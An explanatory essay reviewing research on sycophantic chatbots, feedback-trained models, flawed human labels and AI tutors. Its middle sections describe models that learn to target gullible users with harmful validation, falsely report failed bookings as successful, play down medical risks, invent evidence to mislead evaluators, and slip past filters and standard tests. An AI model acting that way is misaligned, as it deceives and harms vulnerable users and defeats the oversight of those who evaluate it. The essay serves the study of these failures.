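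Political opinions raise the same difficulty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people then rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also considered the sycophantic replies better and were keener to use them again. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that it was the validation that people enjoyed. An extreme opinion may be correct, but most people who rate their intelligence higher after a brief conversation about politics are probably mistaken.

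### A task with right answers

Software is a better place to look for errors because a program either works or doesn't. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted faults. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. With both chatbots, another language model with access to the solutions identified any misconceptions in the student's messages. The less sycophantic chatbot tended to correct these, while the other had instructions to go along with them.

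With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed on average 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally, but the chatbots' replies differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and then spent several rounds trying to get that code to run.

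Students also took a quiz before and after each task, rating 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues flipped the sign for false statements and then averaged the ratings. This average rose significantly only with the less sycophantic chatbot, and the gain came mainly from beliefs that had been wrong. The number of statements students got right did not differ detectably between the chatbots.

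Bo and colleagues describe the result as better calibration, but their measure is not a proper scoring rule. Like the absolute penalty on forecasts, it rewards exaggerated confidence. The quiz shows that correction moved students' confidence towards the truth, but not whether they ended up as confident as they should have been.

The students' ratings hardly reflected any of this. Students found the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more sycophantic. Some blamed their poor results on having asked bad questions. Students did give the less sycophantic chatbot more credit for suggesting alternatives and for improving the program. With only 24 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the other ratings, in either direction.

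Users can only rate a chatbot higher for correcting them if they come to accept the correction. One student believed that the program was not overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice, still held the original belief at the end, and rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

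The study also made correction unusually easy, because the chatbot received a list of the student's misconceptions, prepared with access to the solutions. An ordinary chatbot has no such list and has to work out whether the user is wrong.

### Sycophantic but still informative

The largest of these experiments on decisions suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or made their decision without a chatbot.

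The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that this was about average. Yet people who used the ordinary chatbot moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between those who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

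The extra-sycophantic chatbot removed most of this benefit, but it left people no further apart than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that sycophancy pulls people towards their initial views, but that the useful information in the chatbot's replies usually outweighs this effect.

This is compatible with the other experiments because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, and Bo and colleagues compared more sycophancy with less. Neither study had a group that worked without AI. A sycophantic chatbot can be better for the user than no chatbot and worse than an honest one, much as an agreeable but well-informed friend would be. The number task is different because the chatbot provided only examples, so once it had chosen them to fit the user's guess, the user could learn nothing else from it.

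Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were if anything less willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain likewise found that extra flattery did not raise ratings in policy discussions, although their default chatbot was already agreeable. In three sets of test questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

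People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version and trusted it less, rating their trust at 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26 for the default. They also found it less respectful than any of the other three versions. Opinions changed about equally often in all four groups, in 36% to 39% of discussions. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Since the topics had no correct answers, this may have been healthy doubt or just discouragement.

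Together, these results suggest that ratings rise as a chatbot goes from blunt disagreement to ordinary agreeableness, then level off or drop if it becomes more agreeable still. If so, optimizing for ratings would not make chatbots ever more flattering, or more corrective. The levelling-off is uncertain, because users in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update preferred a version that staff considered too sycophantic.

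### Does correction cost approval, or only its tone?

A developer could avoid the problem if users objected only to how they were corrected. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether this is the case, because their accuracy-first version had instructions both to push back directly and to skip unnecessary praise.

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments separated the effect of agreement from that of style. They wrote the agreeing and the disapproving replies in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no detectable difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how highly they rated the reply's quality. Agreement affected all three. At least for personal conflicts, people rate a disapproving reply lower, and a warmer tone does not make up for it.

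Students in Bo and colleagues' study did not give detectably lower ratings to the less sycophantic chatbot, which corrected people in a friendly way, with openings such as "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". People probably find it easier to hear that a program has a fault than that they have treated a friend badly. That would explain why correction lowered approval only in the other study, but nobody has tested this by putting both kinds of error in the same experiment.

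Compliments can make people trust an agreeable chatbot less. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) separately varied whether a chatbot complimented users and whether it shifted its position towards theirs. The 224 participants found a chatbot that did both less authentic and less trustworthy, but they trusted a chatbot more when it shifted its position in a neutral tone. Some of Bo and colleagues' students said that they treat a gushing tone as a sign that an answer may be wrong. If so, a developer who responds to complaints by removing a sycophantic chatbot's compliments could leave users with less warning of errors without correcting them any more often.

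*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer by asking each question with and without a wrong belief from the user. Any additional mistakes when the belief is present must come from the model following the user. As the title indicates, the warmer models can follow users more. Developers therefore can't assume that making an honest chatbot warmer will leave its correction of users unchanged.

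### Effects that take longer than a session

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. The median person spent 5.4 minutes on the number task, and even Bo and colleagues' sessions ended within 90 minutes. Willingness to use a chatbot again is also only a stated intention. A single session can't show whether users more often tire of agreement or come to depend on it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 participants. By the end of the three-week study, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel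 understood and not because they thought its advice was better.

Choosing a chatbot in order to feel understood is harder to call a mistake, because someone who gets what they want has not been fooled. The error, if there is one, is failing to foresee later effects, such as enjoying their friends' company less. Ratings collected at the end of each chat would miss an effect that appears a few weeks later.

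Short studies can also make correction look more effective than it is. In an MIT Media Lab study that ran over several sessions, people's judgements were about 21 percentage points more accurate while a chatbot was helping them, but their unaided judgement did not improve on average. The chatbot had corrected individual answers, and people kept making the same kind of mistake without it.

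## Chatbots trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a chatbot learns when it is trained on its users' ratings, whereas the experiments described so far tested how finished chatbots affect people. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognize those users and encourage their bad ideas, while treating everyone else well. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behavior, but not how often it does with real users.

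### How the training worked

Standard preference training compares two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up applies to only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to thousands of simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different opening situations for these chats.
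2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth get a thumbs-down. In a batch of 160, that makes ten of each.
4. KTO makes the model more likely to write replies like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to write replies like those with a thumbs-down.

The original model rarely behaved harmfully, though it sometimes did when advising on risky actions. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training, which continued until the ratings stopped rising.

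Step 3 may help explain how this happened so quickly. A thumbs-up depends on how a conversation compares with the rest of the batch, so some conversations get one even if every reply is responsible. Suppose the users want permission to smoke and every reply advises against it. The least firm replies get the thumbs-up, so the next round's replies are a little weaker, and the process repeats.

### Four settings and four weaknesses

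| Setting | Simulated user | Weakness | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit | Likes validation | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket | Can't see that the booking failed | Claim success or discourage the booking |
| Risky actions | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Gives ratings before the harm appears | Play down the risks |
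| Politics | Asks a question that hints at a political view | Likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy-style chats covered 12 problems, including gambling, drug use and violence. In one, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of stealing medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and suggested ways to avoid getting caught. Many of these users said they were trying to stop, so giving in would be a mistake by their own standards.

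In the booking chats, the reservation system always returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user really wanted to go, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. It created a false belief instead of preserving an existing one, and even a careful user could not have spotted the lie during the chat.

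In the chats about risky actions, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a day's medicine. The trained model replied that one missed dose would probably make little difference. Simulated users who took the risk reported a good experience, which could raise their next rating. The chats lasted only two turns, so the organ rejection that the medicine prevents could never affect the score.

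The political chats had no correct answers to check against, but the model ended up agreeing with almost anything users said. For example, it praised Stalin when a user hinted that leaders sometimes need to use force.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user would reward harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value a hard truth, so they next simulated two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings for validation, and the others gave high ratings for compassionate advice that set limits. The model received a short profile of each user, similar to what a commercial chatbot might remember from earlier chats. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as people who made their own decisions.

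When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to act harmfully with them. Carroll says in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that the model treated the other 98% much as it had before training. The researchers illustrated this with two profiles of a restaurant owner called Mateo, which differed only in his character traits. Both Mateos sent the same message asking for help with the anger that was hurting his staff and marriage. The model praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at his staff more often.

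Suppose, as an invented example, that gameable users rate validation at 9 and good advice at 4, while other users rate validation at 2 and good advice at 8. A chatbot then gets the highest ratings by validating gameable users and giving other users good advice.

| What the model does | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 7.92 |
| Validates everyone | 2.14 |
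| Validates only gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting adds only 0.1 to the average score, but it is still the highest-scoring policy. If a model couldn't tell users apart, validating everyone would raise its score only if more than about 55% of them were gameable. If it can tell them apart, the same threshold applies to each user, so validating a user raises the expected score whenever their profile makes them more than about 55% likely to be gameable.

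The smaller the gameable group, therefore, the clearer the cues must be. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to push the probability that a user showing it is gameable past 55%. If 50% are gameable, slightly more than 1.2 times as common is enough.

Follow-up experiments used less obvious cues. In one, gameable users' profiles mentioned red objects and the others' mentioned blue ones. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In two harder versions, the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model had to rely partly or entirely on what the user said next. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users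 and 20% of conversations with the others. These results show that a model can learn from weak or arbitrary cues. But half of the users in every follow-up experiment were gameable, so the results don't show that a model would learn from such cues when only 2% are.

The researchers' summary, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, reports that gameable users were harmed about as much when they were rare as when they were common. It suggests that the number of examples from such users matters more than their share of the data. A company with a million rated conversations would still have 20,000 from a group that supplied 2% of them.

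### Why average scores miss the problem

If a model harms every gameable user and nobody else, 98% of its conversations look fine. The average rating is even more misleading, because targeting those users raises it.

Another reason standard tests miss the problem is that they don't include the profiles that trigger the behaviour. This is true of all three tests that Williams and colleagues ran, which were two sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues and one test of toxic language. The table shows the results for therapy-style talk, with higher scores being worse.

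| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained with all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained with 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model, so a developer relying on these tests would have seen no reason to withhold it from release.

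A better evaluation would include users' profiles and report results separately for different groups. Profiles could change the results a lot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding one increased inappropriate agreement in every model they tested. In a discussion below the summary, the researchers said that such tests would be cheap enough to run regularly on users' stored memories and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour. However, outside testers usually have no access to those memories.

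The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an earlier version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a model trained with users of whom 10% were gameable and had it write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Occasionally it was more revealing, and in one case it included a plan to validate a drug user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so even this line is weak evidence of intent.

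### Two remedies that left the incentive in place

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's test scores, as the table shows, which made the model look safer.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best, and it backfired in the booking chats, where the model stopped claiming false successes and began talking users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking system failed, the model hid the failure by agreeing that subtitles could be tiring and suggesting the user try a shorter film first.

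The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and risky-action chats, the judge often missed subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political chats, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones. If slightly worse replies consistently earn better ratings, a model may learn to give replies worse than any in its training data. A filter would then have to remove that pattern as well as the worst examples.

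Both remedies left users' ratings as the goal, and gameable users still gave higher ratings for validation. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, with each detector pushing the manipulation into a subtler form. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that later researchers have tried adding rewards that target deception or using a model's own monitoring signals. These methods seem better suited to false bookings than to therapy, where a model can do harm without lying, by approving a bad plan. Collecting ratings after users had experienced the consequences would change the incentive more directly.

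### How realistic was the experiment?

The simulated users were unusually easy to learn from because the gameable ones consistently rewarded validation. Real people's ratings vary with their mood, and most replies get no rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking system to always fail and for risky choices to always feel good, but they argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That minority probably exists, but the 2% result also depends on cues that reliably identify its members. In the simulation, those cues were explicit statements in the user profiles, such as a note that the user believes the chatbot's advice is infallible.

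Real chatbots may have to infer such traits from long conversations. More capable models are probably better at this, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes larger models' greater sycophancy to their skill at inferring users' biases. But some of the large Claude models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested almost never agreed inappropriately. Williams and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters and again found more harmful behaviour after training, though these models are far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026.

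*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) offers some support for the idea that a small group of users can affect training. A model's rate of deception rose from 26.9% to 30.5% when 10% of the users in the training data were biased, and to 33.5% when 50% were, so most of the increase had appeared at 10%. But these figures are averages, so they don't show whether the model singled out the users who had rewarded deception.

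Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. This fits their finding, but such platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has published results from training a much larger model on real reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a Meta AI reply. People used it on only about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a chatbot with 70 billion parameters.

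The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. The replies became more "positive and bubbly", while the scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts also taught the model to end chats with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when saying goodbye.

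This confirms that a model can learn to game real approval scores, although an affectionate goodbye is much less harmful than encouraging an addiction. The safety reward may have prevented worse behaviour. Han and colleagues were trying to raise positive reactions, not looking for targeting. An overall count of hearts can't show whether a few susceptible users received different advice.

OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to train the GPT-4o update it withdrew. More recently, Meta has described using ratings cautiously in a product whose stated goal is engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward and relied mostly on trained annotators who compared replies. They used predictions of whether a user would give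 a thumbs-up or continue chatting only to help select training examples.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The other version scored unusually well with the reward model, but engagement depth, Meta's measure of how much effort engaged users put in, fell by 2.9%. The team then limited how far a new version could outscore the old one on the reward model. This limit guards against flaws in the reward model, but it would not stop a harmful reply that keeps someone chatting, because Meta still judges success by engagement.

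Using annotators makes targeting harder. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. The protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, as some of Meta's do, because their messages can reveal what they like. And even when annotators are anonymous, a model can still exploit mistakes that most of them share.

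## Training on human labels that contain predictable mistakes

Annotators make consistent mistakes. They miss bugs in code, trust confident wording and, like users, tend to favour answers that agree with them. A model trained to match their judgements scores best by matching these mistakes as well.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the label

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It considers many plans, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake while the video looks just as good.

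If the system correctly predicts a video of a fake diamond, it has presumably worked out that the diamond is fake. Christiano and colleagues want to train it to report this when people ask whether the real diamond is still there. But people can write training answers only for cases they understand, and two ways of answering fit those cases equally well. An *honest reporter* states in plain language what the system has worked out. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would say. They give the same answer whenever the person is right, but if a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the honest reporter says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is safe.

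The same choice arises with ordinary facts. If most annotators believe a popular myth, a model can state the truth or repeat the myth, but only the myth matches their labels.

### Predictable and random mistakes

Suppose annotators label 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, all on popular myths. A human simulator, which predicts what the annotators will say, can foresee these mistakes and match all 1,000 labels. An honest reporter, which gives the correct answers, matches only 950, so training favours the human simulator. Collecting 10,000 labels from the same people would widen the gap from 50 labels to 500. Testing both models on new labels from these annotators wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the human simulator would score 100% and the honest reporter 95%.

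Now suppose the annotators know all the answers but press the wrong key 50 times. Nobody can foresee which questions this will affect, so the human simulator's best guess is always the correct answer, and both models match 950 labels. A model could memorize the 50 wrong labels, but this wouldn't help it with new questions.

| Mistakes in 1,000 labels | Honest reporter matches | Human simulator matches |
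|---|---|---|
| 50 predictable | 950 | 1,000 |
| 30 predictable, 20 random | 950 | 980 |
| 50 random | 950 | 950 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even with perfect labels, an AI scores equally well by telling the truth or by saying what humans believe. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI will then choose between the two for inscrutable reasons, "or just flip a coin".

Taking the majority answer from several annotators reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. If three annotators each get a random 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another, their majority answer is wrong only about 2.8% of the time. If they share a misconception about the same 10%, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction,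 which quality checks that look for disagreement between raters would miss. This is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Averaging several reward models has a similar limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines which part of their error remains after averaging and how a search for high-scoring answers can exploit it.

### Strong models trained by weaker ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a model copies its teacher's mistakes, using small language models in place of human annotators. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it did imperfectly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was

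share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, students usually beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%.

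Students did copy some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ordinary training should produce a perfect copy of the teacher. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but this encouraging result may not carry over to human teachers. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to predict than a small model's mistakes.

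Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping the number of mistakes the same. In a simplified test on science questions, students trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than the labels, but students barely improved when the teacher's errors were easy to reproduce exactly. In another test, they added the teacher's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?"

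| Questions | Gap recovered, ordinary training | Gap recovered, with confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 20% | about 80% |
| With the teacher's answer added | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The confidence reward encourages the student to be sure of its own answers even when they contradict the labels. It worked well on the original questions but helped little once the student could read the teacher's answer. When a user states an opinion, a chatbot has a similar shortcut if raters tend to reward agreement.

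*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on flawed labels removes some errors. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and if a model already understands a subject, the truth may be a simpler fit to the labels than the mistakes are. But "agree with the user" is also a simple pattern that can fit many labels.

Later work looks more closely at which mistakes students learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the teacher needs to be well calibrated as well as accurate, and warns against training the student too long. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), choosing teachers by accuracy alone can fail badly because a teacher's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

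Other researchers try to filter the labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate which of its labels are reliable. This method cannot be used when the teacher is a person.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

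In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human judges directly. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model wrote code. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes and could run the code. For 250 questions per task, these judges evaluated answers the model gave before and after preference training.

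The training scores for reading came from two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. A program earned a point if it passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
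| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers more convincing but hardly more correct. The reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

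However, the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. The model in training was given only the beginning, which left out information needed to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn a high reward with a persuasive argument.

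Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the model or another change probably also mattered. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short too.

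Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage but still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The study is therefore good evidence that training against a badly informed judge can produce answers that mislead better-informed people, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training does so. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect usually is.

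### Describing the judge's mistakes to the model

If developers know what kind of mistake their annotators make, they can include that information in training. Harris and colleagues did this with simple sums, where a simulated user proposed an answer and the model had to say whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values of s are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that can't determine s gains nothing by checking the sum.

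The researchers added a label to each prompt indicating how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. False agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. But three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement.

They also trained a model on politically slanted answers, labelling each with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop.

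Developers can also edit a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues could not cleanly remove reward models' bias towards agreement, but they had more success with the models' bias towards confidence. All five reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Deleting the internal direction that tracked such phrases reduced this preference. Correcting a known bias can also go too far. Several newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, now penalized long answers even when they were right.

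### Labelling only what people can judge

A developer could drop the questions people get wrong and hope the model also answers honestly where nobody can check. In the example with 1,000 labels, this removes the human simulator's advantage without giving the honest reporter one. Christiano and colleagues worry that training could still produce the human simulator, because predicting people may be simpler than translating a complicated system's knowledge into human terms.

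The questions people get wrong are also hard to find. Asking annotators to skip questions they are unsure about removes few stable errors, because people are often confident when they make them, as the café owner was.

Burns and colleagues tested whether training on easy cases carries over to hard ones, using correct labels throughout. Models trained on easy chess puzzles often improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest they did about as well as an untrained model, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the full range. Training on easy cases can therefore work, but a developer can't rely on it without testing the model on hard ones.

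Another approach is to get labels from someone who knows more than the usual annotator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who secretly tampers with the vault's camera and then labels the video. If such labels replaced the 50 mistaken ones, training would favour the honest reporter, which would match all 1,000 labels, while a simulator of the ordinary annotator would match only 950.

Their objection is that the system could learn to predict what the best-informed person would say. Those predictions would also match every label, but they would still mislead people about anything that no human understands. This is a serious problem for the very advanced systems they have in mind. But a system that answered like the best-informed person would already correct errors about popular myths or the survival of cafés.

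### Checking answers by proof or execution

A computer can score some answers without human judgment, by running a program or checking each step of a proof. An answer that looks right to people but fails the check scores nothing. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

But people can still introduce mistakes through the tests they choose. In a pilot study, the programming students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Models trained on the two easiest tests learned to write faulty programs that passed the students' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and the evaluator could quickly find its fault.

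A valid proof covers every case in the theorem, so it is a stricter check than a few tests, but someone still has to state the right theorem. Neither method can be used to predict whether a café will succeed. The closest equivalent for that question is feedback given after the outcome is known.

### Helping the judge through debate or AI critique

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. An AI *critic* points out possible mistakes before the person gives a label. Suppose a critic helps annotators fix 40 of their 50 mistakes. The honest reporter now matches 990 of the 1,000 labels and a simulator of the assisted annotators matches all of them, so the advantage of copying people shrinks from 50 labels to 10. If the critic makes annotators unsure about the last 10 and the developer leaves those labels out, the advantage disappears.

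Christiano and colleagues think that a system that can predict both the truth and human judgements should find such mistakes fairly easily, by looking for places where the two differ. However, the critic also needs the right incentive. If it scores a point whenever the annotator changes a label, it gains as much from persuading the annotator to change a correct label as from fixing a wrong one. Scoring it on questions with known answers would reward real corrections.

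Debate gives each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but both still compete for the judge's approval. If people tend to trust invented statistics, as some of Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, the winner may be the side that invents more convincing ones. An opponent who can expose the invention reduces this advantage if the judge can check who is right.

Help from AI may also become expensive. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training a system to explain why a protein folds a certain way could cost much more than training one only to predict the fold. Developers would then be tempted to use the cheaper system, which doesn't explain its predictions.

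Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping people judge AI answers hasn't tested that help on subtle, misleading errors. A direct test would give assisted and unassisted people the same answers from a model trained to win approval, then compare how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects.

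## AI tutors judged by satisfaction or by learning

Students tend to judge how much they have learned by how easy the learning felt. They can follow every step as a teacher solves an equation and feel that they understand the method, but trying to solve it themselves first often teaches them more, even though they may get stuck and feel that they have learned little. An AI tutor scored on students' ratings could therefore do better by making lessons feel easy than by making students practise.

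A test taken without help measures the outcome fairly directly, at least for students who want to learn the material. A student who only wants to finish their homework isn't making a mistake by asking for the answers.

### Active classes and polished lectures

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared two ways of teaching introductory physics to 149 Harvard students. They randomly split the students between two rooms. In one room, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved sample problems while students filled in the solutions. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. Both groups got the same slides and handouts. In the next class, on a different topic, the groups swapped methods.

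After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test, written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials. After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A university that chose between the methods by these ratings would have kept the less effective one.

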